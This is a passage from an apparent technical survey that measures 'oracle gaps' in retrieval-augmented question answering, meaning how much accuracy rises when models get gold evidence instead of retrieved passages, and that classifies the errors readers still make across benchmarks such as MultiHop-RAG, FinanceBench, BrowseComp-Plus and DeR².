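Published oracle gaps range from about 5 percentage points to nearly 80. The studies differ in how many facts a question needs, how much text the retriever searches, whether the system can search more than once, and how capable the reader is. They also supply different things as oracle context, so two gaps of the same size can have different causes.

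Most of the recent figures come from four studies. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (October 2026) covers questions about news articles and scientific papers. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (Kobeissi and Langlais, 2026) uses company filings. *M4-RAG* (Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions about photographs. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests agents, which write their own queries and can search many times before answering.

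The last three rows of the table are older results from *Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (Krishna, Krishna and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the FRAMES benchmark; *MultiHop-RAG* (Tang and Yang, 2024); and *FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023).

| Benchmark and date of test | Reader | Retrieved context | Oracle context | R | O | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHop-RAG, 2026 | GPT-5 | 10 chunks from 609 articles | All needed articles and 20 others | 60% | 86% | 26 |
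| MultiHop-RAG, 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | Same | Same | 44% | 78% | 34 |
| MultiHop-RAG, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Same | Same | 52.5% | 88.5% | 36 |
| QASPER, 2026 | GPT-5 | 3 paragraphs from 11 papers | The same 11 papers | 55.3 | 60.5 | 5 |
| QASPER, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | Same | 56.6 | 69.7 | 13 |
| FinanceBench, 2026 | Qwen2.5-7B | 5 chunks from all filings | 5 chunks from the gold pages | 12% | 34% | 22 |
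| WorldCuisines, 2025 | Gemma 3 27B | 5 passages | A human description of the dish | 63.8% | 78.4% | 15 |
| CVQA, 2025 | Gemma 3 27B | 5 passages | A caption written from the answer | 72.6% | 98.6% | 26 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 2025 | GPT-4.1 | Repeated searches, dense retriever | All marked evidence documents | 35.4% | 93.5% | 58 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 2025 | GPT-4.1 | Repeated searches, BM25 | Same | 14.6% | 93.5% | 79 |
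| FRAMES, 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4 documents, BM25 | All needed articles | 47.4% | 72.9% | 26 |
| MultiHop-RAG, 2024 | GPT-4 | Retrieved chunks | The gold evidence | 56% | 89% | 33 |
| FinanceBench, 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | Chunks from all filings | The gold pages | 19% | 85% | 66 |

The QASPER figures are average marks out of 100 from a judge model that could give half credit. The others are percentages of questions answered correctly.

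### Finding one fact and finding all of them

Each question in the MultiHop-RAG benchmark needs two to four facts from different news articles. In a 2026 test, researchers split the benchmark's 609 articles into 6,296 chunks of 256 tokens and ranked the chunks by similarity to each question. The top ten chunks contained at least one needed fact for 82% of 2,255 questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%. For those labeled as inference questions, the top ten contained all the needed facts 8% of the time.

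A simple model explains most of that difference. If a retriever finds each needed fact with probability p, independently of the others, then for a question that needs n facts

P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

P(all found) = pⁿ

With p = 0.5, the probability of retrieving at least one fact is 75% for questions that need two facts, 87.5% for three, and 94% for four. The probability of retrieving all of them is 25%, 12.5%, and 6%. Each additional fact therefore makes the retriever look better on the any-fact count and worse on the all-fact count. In a sample of 50 questions, the first ten chunks contained 49.6% of the individual facts, which is about the assumed p, and the model's predictions are close to the observed 82% and 19%.

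The researchers ran three readers on those 50 questions, with different numbers of chunks. They prompted the readers for an answer and the lines that supported it.

| Input | Questions with all facts present | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 chunks | 14% | 58% | 42% | 38% |
| 10 chunks | 28% | 60% | 48% | 44% |
| 25 chunks | 44% | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| 50 chunks | 58% | 72% | 70% | 64% |
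| 100 chunks | 64% | 76% | 68% | 62% |
| 200 chunks | 90% | 76% | 74% | 66% |
| All needed articles and 20 others | 100% | 86% | 82% | 78% |

Accuracy can exceed all-fact recall. With four chunks, GPT-5 had complete evidence for 14% of the questions and answered 58% correctly, so it got at least 44% of all questions right without complete evidence. Some of these answers were probably guesses, since 37 of the 50 questions ask for a comparison or the order of events, and such questions often have yes-or-no answers. The model may also have recalled some answers from training or found support in text that nobody had marked as evidence.

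Retrieving more chunks helped, with diminishing returns. Going from 4 to 200 chunks raised the share of questions with complete evidence by 76 points but GPT-5's accuracy by only 18. At 200 chunks, the input was nearly as long as the oracle input (about 51,000 tokens against 58,000), but accuracy was still 8 to 12 points lower than with oracle context. Only 10% of questions still had incomplete evidence, so missing evidence can explain at most 10 points of the gap.

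These numbers are rough because they come from 50 questions. If we treat the two conditions as separate samples, the 95% margin of error on GPT-5's 26-point gap is about 17 points either way, though comparing the answers question by question would probably narrow it. A run on 200 questions with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 found a 36-point gap, which is better evidence that the gap is large.

A more serious problem is that the retriever searched a much larger pool of articles than the oracle reader received. The gap therefore reflects failures to find the right articles as well as failures to find the right passages in them. The researchers leave testing with equal pools on this benchmark to future work.

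### Equal pools and larger collections

Their second benchmark does use equal pools. It adapts QASPER, a set of questions about language-processing papers, by mixing the right paper with ten others and adding a short cue to each question, such as an author's surname. The oracle reader received all 11 papers, while the other reader received three paragraphs that the retriever chose from them.

On the 38 questions that had an answer, five proprietary models scored 5 to 13 points higher with the full papers than with the better of two layouts for the retrieved paragraphs. Over all 50 questions, the two conditions looked roughly equal, and GPT-5 scored higher with retrieval (55 against 48). The other 12 questions had no answer in the paper, so the correct response was to decline. Models often decline when retrieval fails, which earns credit on those questions. With the retrieved paragraphs in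 rank order, the models declined 24–40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13–18% with the full papers. A benchmark that mixes the two kinds of question can therefore hide a real gap on the answerable ones.

The gap can be large even when the pools are equal. In a larger run with 150 answerable questions, it was 7 points for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, 16 for GPT-OSS-120B and 26 for GLM-5.2. Scores from the smaller sample of 38 questions were also unstable. With the full papers, GPT-5 scored 61 on those 38 questions and 76 on the 150.

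Expanding the search from 11 papers to about 280 had surprisingly little effect on these three readers, partly because the retriever could also return ten paragraphs instead of three. Their scores stayed within about four points of their best scores with the 11-paper pool.

Much of the gap in the larger pool came from how the researchers had indexed the paragraphs. A question might mention a paper by a few words of its title, but most paragraphs don't include their paper's title. Adding the title to each paragraph before indexing raised the share of questions with complete evidence from 43.5% to 61.0%. GPT-5's gap fell from 28 points to 15, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 13 to 4. The reader's input format didn't change, so the improvement came from better ranking.

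Chen and colleagues changed only the size of the collection, adding web pages to the 100,195 documents of BrowseComp-Plus until it held 9.8 million. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with a dense retriever but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. The researchers attribute the rise to better estimates of how rare each word is. Qwen3-32B's accuracy was already low with the original collection, so a stronger agent might lose more.

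### The right filing but the wrong page

A retriever can find the right document and still miss the answer when the document is long. Kobeissi and Langlais measured this on 150 FinanceBench questions about company filings. In the standard condition, the retriever chose five chunks from all the filings. In the other two conditions, it chose chunks from only the right filing or only the gold pages of that filing. Kobeissi and Langlais had no separate oracle for chunks, so they measured the word overlap between the retrieved text and the marked evidence instead.

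BGE-M3, a dense retriever, returned at least one chunk from the right filing among its five for 88% of questions. Page recall, the average share of gold pages found, was only 34%. Restricting the search to the right filing raised page recall by 26 points, to 60%. The 12% of questions whose filing the retriever had missed can account for at most 12 of those points. At least 14 points came from questions where it had already found the filing, presumably because chunks from other filings had taken some of the five places. Counting a document as found when any chunk of it appears therefore makes document search look like a smaller problem than it is.

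They tested answers on the 50 questions that ask for a figure:

| Where the retriever searched | Answers with a matching number |
|---|---|
| All filings, best existing method | 12% |
| The right filing | 26% |
| The gold pages | 34% |
| All filings, with their own page-ranking model | 30% |

The 22-point gap splits into 14 points for finding the filing and 8 for finding the page, though the best existing method also rewrote queries and reranked results, which the oracle runs did not. The paper's page-ranking model, trained on other FinanceBench questions, got 15 questions right, only two more than a search restricted to the right filing. On earnings reports, it found only 10% of the gold pages, compared with 36% for the best existing method. The conference version, *Measuring and Closing the Retrieval Gap in Financial Question Answering*, concludes that no single method closes the gap uniformly.

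The original FinanceBench results from 2023 can be split in a similar way for a stronger reader, GPT-4 Turbo. It answered 19% of questions correctly when retrieving from one index of all the filings, 50% when retrieving from an index of only the right filing, and 85% when given the gold pages. Each step raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

### Oracle text written from the answer

The two M4-RAG gaps in the first table differ partly because their oracle texts came from different sources. Anugraha and colleagues used human-written descriptions of the dishes for WorldCuisines, a set of questions about food. CVQA, which covers a wider range of cultural topics, has no marked evidence, so they had a large model write a caption from the image, the question and the correct answer.

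Such a caption can leak the answer, as can other text written for a test, and all 11 models scored between 94% and 99% with the captions. Four annotators gave each of 200 captions the top mark for relevance, which the researchers say was to be expected given how they made the captions. This check confirms that the captions support the answers, but not that a real document would support them as plainly.

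They also tried using the caption as the search query. With the passages this retrieved, Gemma 3 27B reached 86.9% accuracy on CVQA, compared with 72.6% when the best retriever searched with the question and image. On WorldCuisines, searching with the human description gave 62.7%, slightly below the 63.8% from the question and image. The retrievers also differed, so the wording of the query may not explain the whole difference, but a query written from the answer gives the retriever information that a user wouldn't have.

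The 15-point gap on WorldCuisines is therefore a better guide than the 26-point gap on CVQA to how much good evidence would help. On both benchmarks, Gemma scored slightly lower with retrieved passages than with none (72.6% against 74.3% on CVQA, and 63.8% against 66.2% on WorldCuisines).

### Better readers can widen or narrow the gap

The gap can be small for a weak reader because it makes poor use of even the right passage. In Tang and Yang's 2024 test, which used the same retriever for every model, replacing retrieved chunks with gold evidence raised accuracy by 33 points for GPT-4 but by only 4 points each for Claude 2.1, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral.

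The prompt can have a similar effect. In the 2026 MultiHop-RAG test, when GPT-OSS-120B only had to answer, it scored 47.5% with retrieved context and 75.0% with oracle context, a gap of 27.5 points. When it also had to cite its evidence, the gap shrank to 12.5 points because its oracle score fell to 54.0%. Anyone who saw only the smaller gap might conclude that the retriever was adequate.

Only the WorldCuisines results support Anugraha and colleagues' claim that the gap widens as models get larger. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the gap on WorldCuisines grew from 4 to 15 points because larger models made better use of the descriptions. On CVQA, it shrank from 30 to 26 points. Even the smallest model scored 95% with the captions, so the oracle score could barely rise, while the larger models' own knowledge raised their scores with retrieved passages.

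### Systems that search again

On multi-hop questions, a system that searches repeatedly can use the results of one search to write the next query. In the FRAMES experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 47% with one search and 66% when it could plan and run several. Its oracle score was 73%, so repeated searching reduced the gap from 26 points to 7.

BrowseComp-Plus is a much harder test of this kind. Its 830 questions describe their subjects through several indirect clues and have an average of about six evidence documents each. When Chen and colleagues used the whole question as a single query, the best retriever found only 14.5% of the evidence documents in its first five results. GPT-4.1 answered 35.4% of the questions correctly when it searched with that retriever, about nine times per question, and 93.5% when it was given all the evidence documents.

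Part of that 58-point gap comes from truncated search results rather than poor ranking. Each result contained only the first 512 tokens of a document, and letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its accuracy to 43.6%. Qwen3-32B had an even larger gap, 73 points, but it searched less than once per question on average, so a better retriever can't help it much.

Later agents have closed most of the gap. GPT-5 reached 70.1% in the original study. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, May 2026) reported 83.1% for GPT-5.5 with BM25, the retriever with which GPT-4.1 had scored only 14.6%. The researchers had tuned BM25 for long documents and let the agent browse up to 1,000 results per search. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, November 2026) reported 94.9% for GPT-5.4. Its system searches long passages but shows the agent only the most relevant snippet from each, and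 the agent can ask for the surrounding text. GPT-5.4 reached 84.7% and 91.5% with two other search systems on the same index.

GPT-5.4's 94.9% with search is slightly higher than GPT-4.1's oracle score, but the two scores come from different readers and different judge models, so they don't show that searching beats having the evidence. Since no oracle score can exceed 100%, GPT-5.4's own gap on these questions is at most about 5 points. The gaps of 58 and 79 points from 2025 are for GPT-4.1 and no longer describe the best search agents.

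GPT-5.4 did worse with the same system on larger collections. It answered 51.3% of 232 questions that required searching six million Wikipedia articles, and 68.4% of 57 questions over 553 million web documents. These questions differ from the full BrowseComp-Plus set, so we can't tell from Vuong and colleagues' results how much of the drop is due to collection size.

### Is retrieval the main bottleneck?

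The title of the October 2026 study answers yes. One way to test the claim is to calculate what share of a system's errors disappears, on balance, when the reader gets the oracle context:

(O − R) / (1 − R)

A share above one half means the oracle context removes more errors than it leaves. The last row of the table uses the scores from Pandey's study of small models, described earlier.

| Reader and benchmark | Error rate with retrieval | Share removed by oracle context |
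|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, BrowseComp-Plus, dense retriever | 65% | 90% |
| GLM-5.2, MultiHop-RAG | 48% | 76% |
| GPT-5, MultiHop-RAG | 40% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B, WorldCuisines | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FinanceBench | 88% | 25% |
| GPT-5, QASPER with equal pools | 45% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Pandey's questions | about 85% | about 9% |

The claim holds for the first three rows, where capable reader models needed evidence from several documents. It fails for both tests of Qwen2.5-7B, which got most questions wrong even with the right text in its input. It also fails for GPT-5 on QASPER, though that estimate is based on 38 questions.

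Models sometimes score lower with oracle context than with retrieved context. In a pilot with ten questions about investment methods, *InvestPhilBench* (2026) reports that two models scored 0.04 to 0.12 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, with three retrieved principles than with the complete document, which served as the oracle. The document contained the needed information but also much other material, which made it harder to read.

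Even where the share is high, the retriever may not be what needs fixing. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave six agents the same retriever and documents on BrowseComp-Plus. On average, the agents found between 52% (GPT-OSS-120B) and 79% (GLM 5.1) of the gold documents, and their accuracy ranged from 38% to 74%. Since the retriever was the same, those differences must come from how the agents searched. Running more searches does not explain the better results, since GLM 5.1 typically ran only 14 per question and GPT-OSS-120B ran 33.

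Five of the six agents had found no gold document in 52–64% of their errors. For the sixth, Kimi K2.6, the figure was 48%. These figures probably understate the role of missing evidence, because an agent was counted as having the evidence if it found just one gold document.

The results from Hsu and colleagues also show how hard it is to decide when a document counts as retrieved. Across each agent's searches, BM25 returned about 94% of evidence documents for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 95% for GPT-5.5, but Haiku answered 54.8% of questions correctly and GPT-5.5 83.1%. Most of the returned documents were far down lists of up to 1,000 results, and an agent saw only the first five excerpts unless it asked for more. Haiku saw excerpts from 58% of the evidence documents and GPT-5.5 from 74%. Haiku's errors could count as failures of reading or of retrieval, depending on whether "retrieved" means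 that the search returned a document or that Haiku saw an excerpt from it.

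## What do readers still get wrong when they have the right passage?

In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, the model had missed a necessary paragraph in 1,248 of the 2,758 failed answers. When the researchers added the missing paragraphs and asked again, 335 of the 1,248 became exact matches, compared with only 17 when they asked again with the original evidence. The remaining 913, plus the 1,510 that had failed despite complete evidence, make 2,423 of the 6,000 answers, or 40%, that failed with every needed paragraph in the input.

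Not all of these failures are reading mistakes. Among the 1,248 answers, those that still failed averaged an F1 of about 31 out of 100, so many must have been partly right or differently worded. Reference answers can also be wrong. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) describes a question about the time between two events. The events were 81 days apart, but the reference answer is "15 weeks", so a reader that correctly answers "just under 12 weeks" gets no credit.

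The supplied context may also lack something the answer depends on. *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* (2026), which studies questions about objects and rooms in videos, checks for this before attributing an error to reasoning. A program tries to compute the answer from the same context the model received, and if it can't, the study classes the context as insufficient. The context for questions about room size, for example, lacked the outline of the floor. Of the model's 27 wrong answers to these questions, 25 were within 5% of the scene's length times its width, and all 25 were too large. For questions about an object's dimensions, the model got 20 of 27 right when the context was sufficient and 9 of 25 when it was not. The check works only for answers that a program can compute, which excludes most questions about prose.

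### A ladder of oracles

Once a reader has the gold passages, it still has to find the relevant part, understand it, combine it with other facts and work out the answer. An experimenter can do these steps for the reader one at a time and see how much the score rises after each. If O₀ is the score with the gold passages, and O₁ to Oₙ are the scores with more and more of the work done, then

1 − O₀ = (O₁ − O₀) + (O₂ − O₁) + … + (1 − Oₙ)

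Each difference is the part of the residual error that disappears when the experimenter does one more step for the reader. The last term is the error that remains when the experimenter has done all of these steps.

The differences can be misleading when an answer has two faults, because it stays wrong until both are fixed, and the whole improvement is then credited to the fault fixed last. Suppose a reader gets 100 questions wrong. In 20 it only looks in the wrong part of the page, in 30 it only misreads the figures, and in 50 it has both problems. Pointing to the right part of the page fixes 20 answers, and stating the figures then fixes the other 80. Misreading now looks four times as important as looking in the wrong place, although misreading affected 80 questions and looking in the wrong place affected 70.

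Help also tends to shorten the input. A list of facts is much shorter than the pages it came from and contains less distracting text, which may explain part of the rise.

The same approach can test whether errors have been labelled correctly. *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark of chemistry questions that involve images, first labelled errors based on the models' written reasoning, then supplied the help that should fix each kind. For errors labelled as misperceptions, a verified description of the chemical structures raised accuracy from 20% in the control condition to 80% for GPT-5.4, and from 15% to 70% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

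In other cases the models identified the structure correctly and had the relevant chemical knowledge, but picked the wrong feature as the main cause. Giving the models both the description and the chemical knowledge raised accuracy on these questions only from 14% to 19% for GPT-5.4 and from 12% to 16% for Qwen, and neither change was statistically significant. The labels therefore predicted quite well which errors the help would fix. The control condition was needed because a model that tries again will get some questions right by luck.

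### DeR²: from papers to concepts

*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a ladder for research-level questions in theoretical subjects. Its benchmark, DeR², comes from ByteDance Seed, the AI research team of the Chinese company ByteDance, and M-A-P, an open-source research community.

The annotators were 81 doctoral students, each working in their own field. For each theoretical paper they chose, published between 2023 and 2025, they wrote a question, a short answer, a list of every concept, theorem or formula needed to reach it, and the reasoning that connects them. Then they assembled a fixed set of other documents, 6.5 on average. At least one document explained each concept, and several distractors covered the same topic but explained none of the concepts. Reviewers checked that no document gave away the answer.

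Ying and colleagues tested 14 models under four conditions. The table gives the average accuracy and the results for six of the models.

| Model | Question only | Relevant papers and distractors | Relevant papers only | Concepts stated outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8% | 71.1% | 71.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2% | 53.7% | 68.3% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5% | 66.0% | 64.8% | 78.3% |
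| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 57.0% | 66.9% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.2% | 45.2% | 59.1% | 74.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 49.3% | 40.0% | 52.0% | 72.4% |
| Average of all 14 | 55.9% | 51.2% | 62.9% | 75.4% |

With the full document set, the models got 48.8% of the questions wrong on average. Removing the distractors lowered the error rate by 11.7 points, and replacing the papers with a list of concepts lowered it by another 12.5. The models still got 24.6% wrong, about half the original error rate, even with every necessary concept in the prompt.

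Ying and colleagues call the difference between the full document set and the stated concepts "retrieval loss". The name is misleading in that the documents are fixed in advance and no retriever is used, but the models did have to do some searching. Their instructions were to list the files in a folder and open them one at a time until they had read enough. A model could therefore fail by never opening the right paper, and distractors make this more likely by adding files to choose from.

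GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lost almost nothing to the distractors, but both gained 12 to 14 points when they received the concepts instead of the papers. If newer models resemble these two, distractors in a small set of documents will matter less than the difficulty of extracting usable theory from a paper.

#### Worse with documents than without

Twelve of the 14 models scored lower with the full document set than with the question alone, one of them by only 0.3 points. Gemini 3 Pro lost 10.5 points and Claude Opus 4.1 lost 9.3. All 14 scored higher with only the relevant papers than with the question alone.

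Ying and colleagues attribute the drop to a failed switch between two ways of reasoning. In their view, a model given documents often abandons a workable line of thought based on its own knowledge, then fails to build a new one from the text. That may explain part of the drop, but the instructions changed too. With documents, the prompt also told the model to cite files, and not to guess or give a final result until it was confident. The question-only prompt included none of this. A model that gives up because it isn't confident scores zero, even though a guess from memory would sometimes have been right.

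Truncation may also have hurt the scores with documents. The software kept only the first and last 15,000 characters of any text longer than 30,000. Thirty thousand characters is about 5,000 words, and many theoretical papers are longer. If the needed theorem was in the middle, the reader never had the evidence. Some of the 12.5-point gap between the relevant papers and the stated concepts could therefore come from missing evidence rather than poor reading.

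These differences affect two of the comparisons less. The prompt was the same with and without distractors, and the question-only and stated-concepts prompts were nearly the same and involved no files. Stating the concepts raised average accuracy by 19.5 points over the question alone, which is good evidence that the models often lacked the concepts, or did not think to use them, but could apply them when they were given.

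#### What the screening rule does to the scores

The annotators tested each question on a particular model, such as DeepSeek-R1-0528 or ByteDance's Doubao with its internet access turned off. They kept the question only if the model failed all three attempts without the concepts and succeeded in one or two of three attempts with them. If the model succeeded all three times with the concepts, the annotators usually made the question harder.

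This rule removes questions that become easy once the concepts are known. If the screening model answers a question correctly with probability q when it has the concepts, the chance that three attempts include both a success and a failure is

1 − q³ − (1 − q)³ = 3q(1 − q)

The chance is 75% when q is 0.5, 27% when q is 0.9, and zero when q is 1. The 24.6% error rate with stated concepts is therefore partly due to the selection, so it doesn't measure how often models fail to apply concepts in general.

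The 14 models averaged 55.9% on the question alone, although the requirement of three failures was supposed to ensure that models couldn't answer from memory. Luck during the screening explains some of this, because a model that is right 30% of the time still fails three times in a row 34% of the time. But luck is unlikely to explain most of it. If the screening model's chances of success were spread evenly from 0 to 100% before the screening, they would average only 20% on the questions that passed. The rest must come from differences between models, prompts or scoring. The researchers scored the answers with a Doubao model, from the same family as two of the tested models.

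#### Error categories

For five of the models, Ying and colleagues set out to sample 50 wrong answers per condition, and the Doubao judge labelled each with one or more of four faults:

- a core concept is missing from the reasoning
- the model misunderstands or misuses a core concept
- the logic of the reasoning is faulty
- a calculation or formula is wrong

When given only the relevant papers, models averaged 34 cases of missing concepts, 37 of faulty logic, 4 of misused concepts and about 3 of calculation errors. Missing concepts and faulty logic often occurred in the same answer, since an argument without the theorem it needs will have a gap.

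The counts for stated concepts are harder to trust because they add up to about 22 per model, when 50 errors with at least one label each should give at least 50. The paper concludes that most of the remaining failures in this condition were procedural, meaning the models had the right concepts but did not carry out the steps. But even here, missing or misused concepts received 13 of the 22 labels.

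The judge also compared the concepts in each model's reasoning with the annotators' list. The five models used 28% of the listed concepts both with the relevant papers and with no papers, but their accuracy was 6.5 points higher with the papers. Either the papers helped in some way other than supplying the listed concepts, or the judge's comparison was too crude to detect a difference in concept use. The models used 69% of the concepts when the prompt stated them.

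### DocScope: pages, regions and facts

*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits reading into finer steps. Its 1,124 questions concern 273 PDF documents averaging 51 pages, many of them full of tables and charts. For each answerable question, human annotators marked the pages that hold the evidence, drew boxes around the relevant regions, and wrote out the facts those regions contain.

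Four models answered the questions in the ordinary way, from the whole document, and then with three levels of help:

1. The model sees only the gold pages.
2. The prompt also describes where on those pages the relevant regions are.
3. The prompt also states the facts in each region.

Supplying the facts raised accuracy most for all four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 70% with the whole document, gained 4.1 points from the gold pages, and reached 92.0% with the facts. Descriptions of the regions added little to the pages, so the facts must account for most of the remaining rise of about 17 points. Ministral3-8B, a small open model, rose from about 36% with the whole document to 78.6% with the facts. Weaker models also gained more from the gold pages, such as Qwen3-VL-235B, which gained 11.6 points.

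Feng and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is extracting facts, not finding the right region. Giving the models the facts helped enough to show that they often fail to extract the right information from the right page. But the test probably understates the difficulty of finding the region. The second level of help described the boxes in words instead of cropping the image, so the model still had to match the description to a place on the page. In the ordinary test, marking the right region was the weakest step for all the models. A cropped image would be a better oracle for this step.

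The facts may also do more than replace reading. A page can contain hundreds of numbers, but the annotators' list has only the relevant ones, about five facts per question, so the model doesn't have to choose between them. If a question asks for a single figure from a table, a fact that states the figure is already the answer, and the model has little to do except copy it. The rise therefore reflects help with selecting the facts as well as reading them. Even so, Sonnet got 8% of the questions wrong with the facts in the prompt, and Ministral got more than 21% wrong.

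The researchers also examined nearly 200 wrong answers by hand and recorded the step where each first went wrong. When the model had found roughly the right region but stated a wrong fact, 76.5% of the errors were perception errors, such as misreading a chart or the text in a table. When the facts were mostly usable and only the final answer was wrong, 30.3% of the errors came from misunderstanding the question and 27.3% from faulty reasoning or calculation. These shares support the result of the ladder and don't depend on how the researchers delivered the help, but the sample is small once divided between four steps.

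### Extracting a statistic from one paragraph

Readers can also struggle with plain text when the answer has several parts that must belong together. Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer (2026) tested this in *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles*, using a collection of 2,257 papers from the social and behavioural sciences. Given a finding from a paper's abstract, the models had to extract the matching hypothesis from the body, then the statistical result that supports or refutes it.

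In the oracle condition, the model received the paragraph that an expert had marked for each task. For the statistical result, it also received the correct hypothesis, so a mistake in the first task couldn't cause one in the second. The table compares F1 scores in this condition with those from the study's most elaborate retrieval method, which supplied five paragraphs.

| Model | Hypothesis, retrieved | Hypothesis, gold | Statistic, retrieved | Statistic, gold |
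|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

Koneru and colleagues conclude that finding the right text is the main constraint for hypotheses, while for statistics the models themselves are also a serious bottleneck. Yet the oracle gap, the improvement from giving models the right text, averages about 0.23 for both tasks, so better retrieval could raise both scores by a similar amount. The tasks differ in how far models fall short even with the right text, by about 0.27 for hypotheses and 0.48 for statistics, so the extraction of statistics would still be only about half right.

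GPT-4 broke each result into components, such as the variables, the direction of the effect, the confidence interval and the type of test. The F1 near 0.5 measures how many of these components match, not how many results are correct, so a model can get credit for extracting the wrong finding. In the researchers' own example, the correct result compares how often people mentioned the basic mental states of two groups (9.7% against 27.6%). The model instead extracted a result about complex mental states (0.5% against 3.6%), but it still got credit for two of the three variables, the direction of the effect, the type of test and the degrees of freedom.

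The score is too harsh in other ways. Each paper has only one annotated result, so another valid result from the same paragraph counts as an error. The researchers also removed all tables, which may have contained some of the details in the expert's annotation. All four models are well behind the best of late 2026. The hypothesis and statistics scores come from different scoring methods, so the size of the difference between the tasks is uncertain. The models' recall with the gold paragraph, between 0.52 and 0.63, is still low for a task that only requires copying from a single paragraph.

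### Kinds of reader error

*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) tests models on faults the researchers considered common in working systems. It has 54 answerable questions about invented companies, products and people, so that models can't answer from memory. Each of these comes with all the evidence it needs mixed in random order with related passages that lack the evidence, at least eight passages in total. Another 60 questions should be declined because the evidence is missing, contradictory or incomplete. Of 15 models from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 87.2% in both Japanese and English. Some categories are so small that the examples are more informative than the rankings. For instance, only 12 questions test combining sources, so one answer changes that category's score by about 8 points.

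The table sorts reader errors by what goes wrong, with examples from this benchmark and the other studies.

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The reader takes the wrong item from the right place | With the gold page in front of it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the wrong row of a table (*DocScope*) |
| It overlooks a qualification | Three companies rent out meeting rooms, and notes change the price at one of them. The model gave that company's basic fee (*LIT-RAGBench*) |
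| It doesn't take an unstated step | A company ranked second in 2025, up one place. Smaller models repeated both facts but did not work out that it had ranked third in 2024 (*LIT-RAGBench*) |
| It names a method but doesn't carry it out | Models recognised an algorithm in a paper, then used a familiar shortcut instead of its steps (*DeR²*) |
| It makes an arithmetic mistake | GPT-5 followed the right steps but made small errors in the calculation (*LIT-RAGBench*) |
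| It answers a different question | Asked for the distance between two objects, the model gave the distance between their centres instead of their nearest surfaces (the video study) |
| It gives the answer in the wrong form | Asked for a capacity in gigabytes, models copied "500 MB" from the text instead of giving 0.5 GB (*LIT-RAGBench*) |
| It loses track of a table's structure | Nearly all models failed when a long table was split between passages in random order (*LIT-RAGBench*) |
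| It declines to answer | Claude Sonnet 4 refused answerable questions (*LIT-RAGBench*) |

A model can misunderstand questions in a consistent way. In *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence*, 225 of the 227 wrong distances were within 5% of the distance between the centres, although the context included the correct measurement. One sentence in the prompt defining the measurement might fix most of these errors, but judged by its accuracy score alone, the model would seem bad at spatial reasoning.

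Readers also often mix up companies or years when the evidence comes from several documents. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on questions about company filings, both with gold context and with retrieval. Accuracy was 18.6% lower on questions that follow one company over several years, and 14.35% lower on questions that compare companies, than on questions about a single disclosure. The researchers link the decline to invented comparisons and to facts assigned to the wrong company or period.

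The failures with split tables could reasonably be blamed on either the reader or the part of the system that supplies its input. Itai and colleagues had repeated the column headings in every piece of the table, so the input contained all the evidence, but models often declined to answer anyway. In an oracle test, this counts as a reading error. But the researchers recommend putting the pieces back in order before passing them to the reader, which a developer could do without changing the reader.

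Refusals can make up most of a model's remaining errors. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 15% of the answerable questions in Japanese and 37% in English. In English, refusals made up at least four-fifths of its errors on those questions, judging by its scores in each category. It was also the most accurate of the 15 models on questions it should have declined, at 95% in Japanese and 97% in English. GPT-4.1 mini refused only 3% of the answerable questions on average, but its accuracy on questions it should have declined was 78% in Japanese and 87% in English. A developer comparing the two by oracle score alone would choose GPT-4.1 mini, because refusals count as errors.

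## Does a correct answer show that the model read and reasoned?

An oracle test counts every correct answer as successful reading, but a model can be right without using the passages properly. To answer the earlier question about the continent where Limonese Creole is spoken, a model should first find the country, Costa Rica. It might instead give an answer learned in training, or copy the only continent named in the text because the question asks for one. It might also find a passage that places Costa Rica in North America and answer from that, without establishing where people speak the language.

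These explanations can overlap. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, describes evidence that a model's weights can directly link the first and last entities in a reasoning chain, so a model can also skip a step by using memory. All of these routes can produce the correct answer, but they fail when the documents differ from what the model learned or when the text mentions a second continent.

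### Answering the whole without the parts

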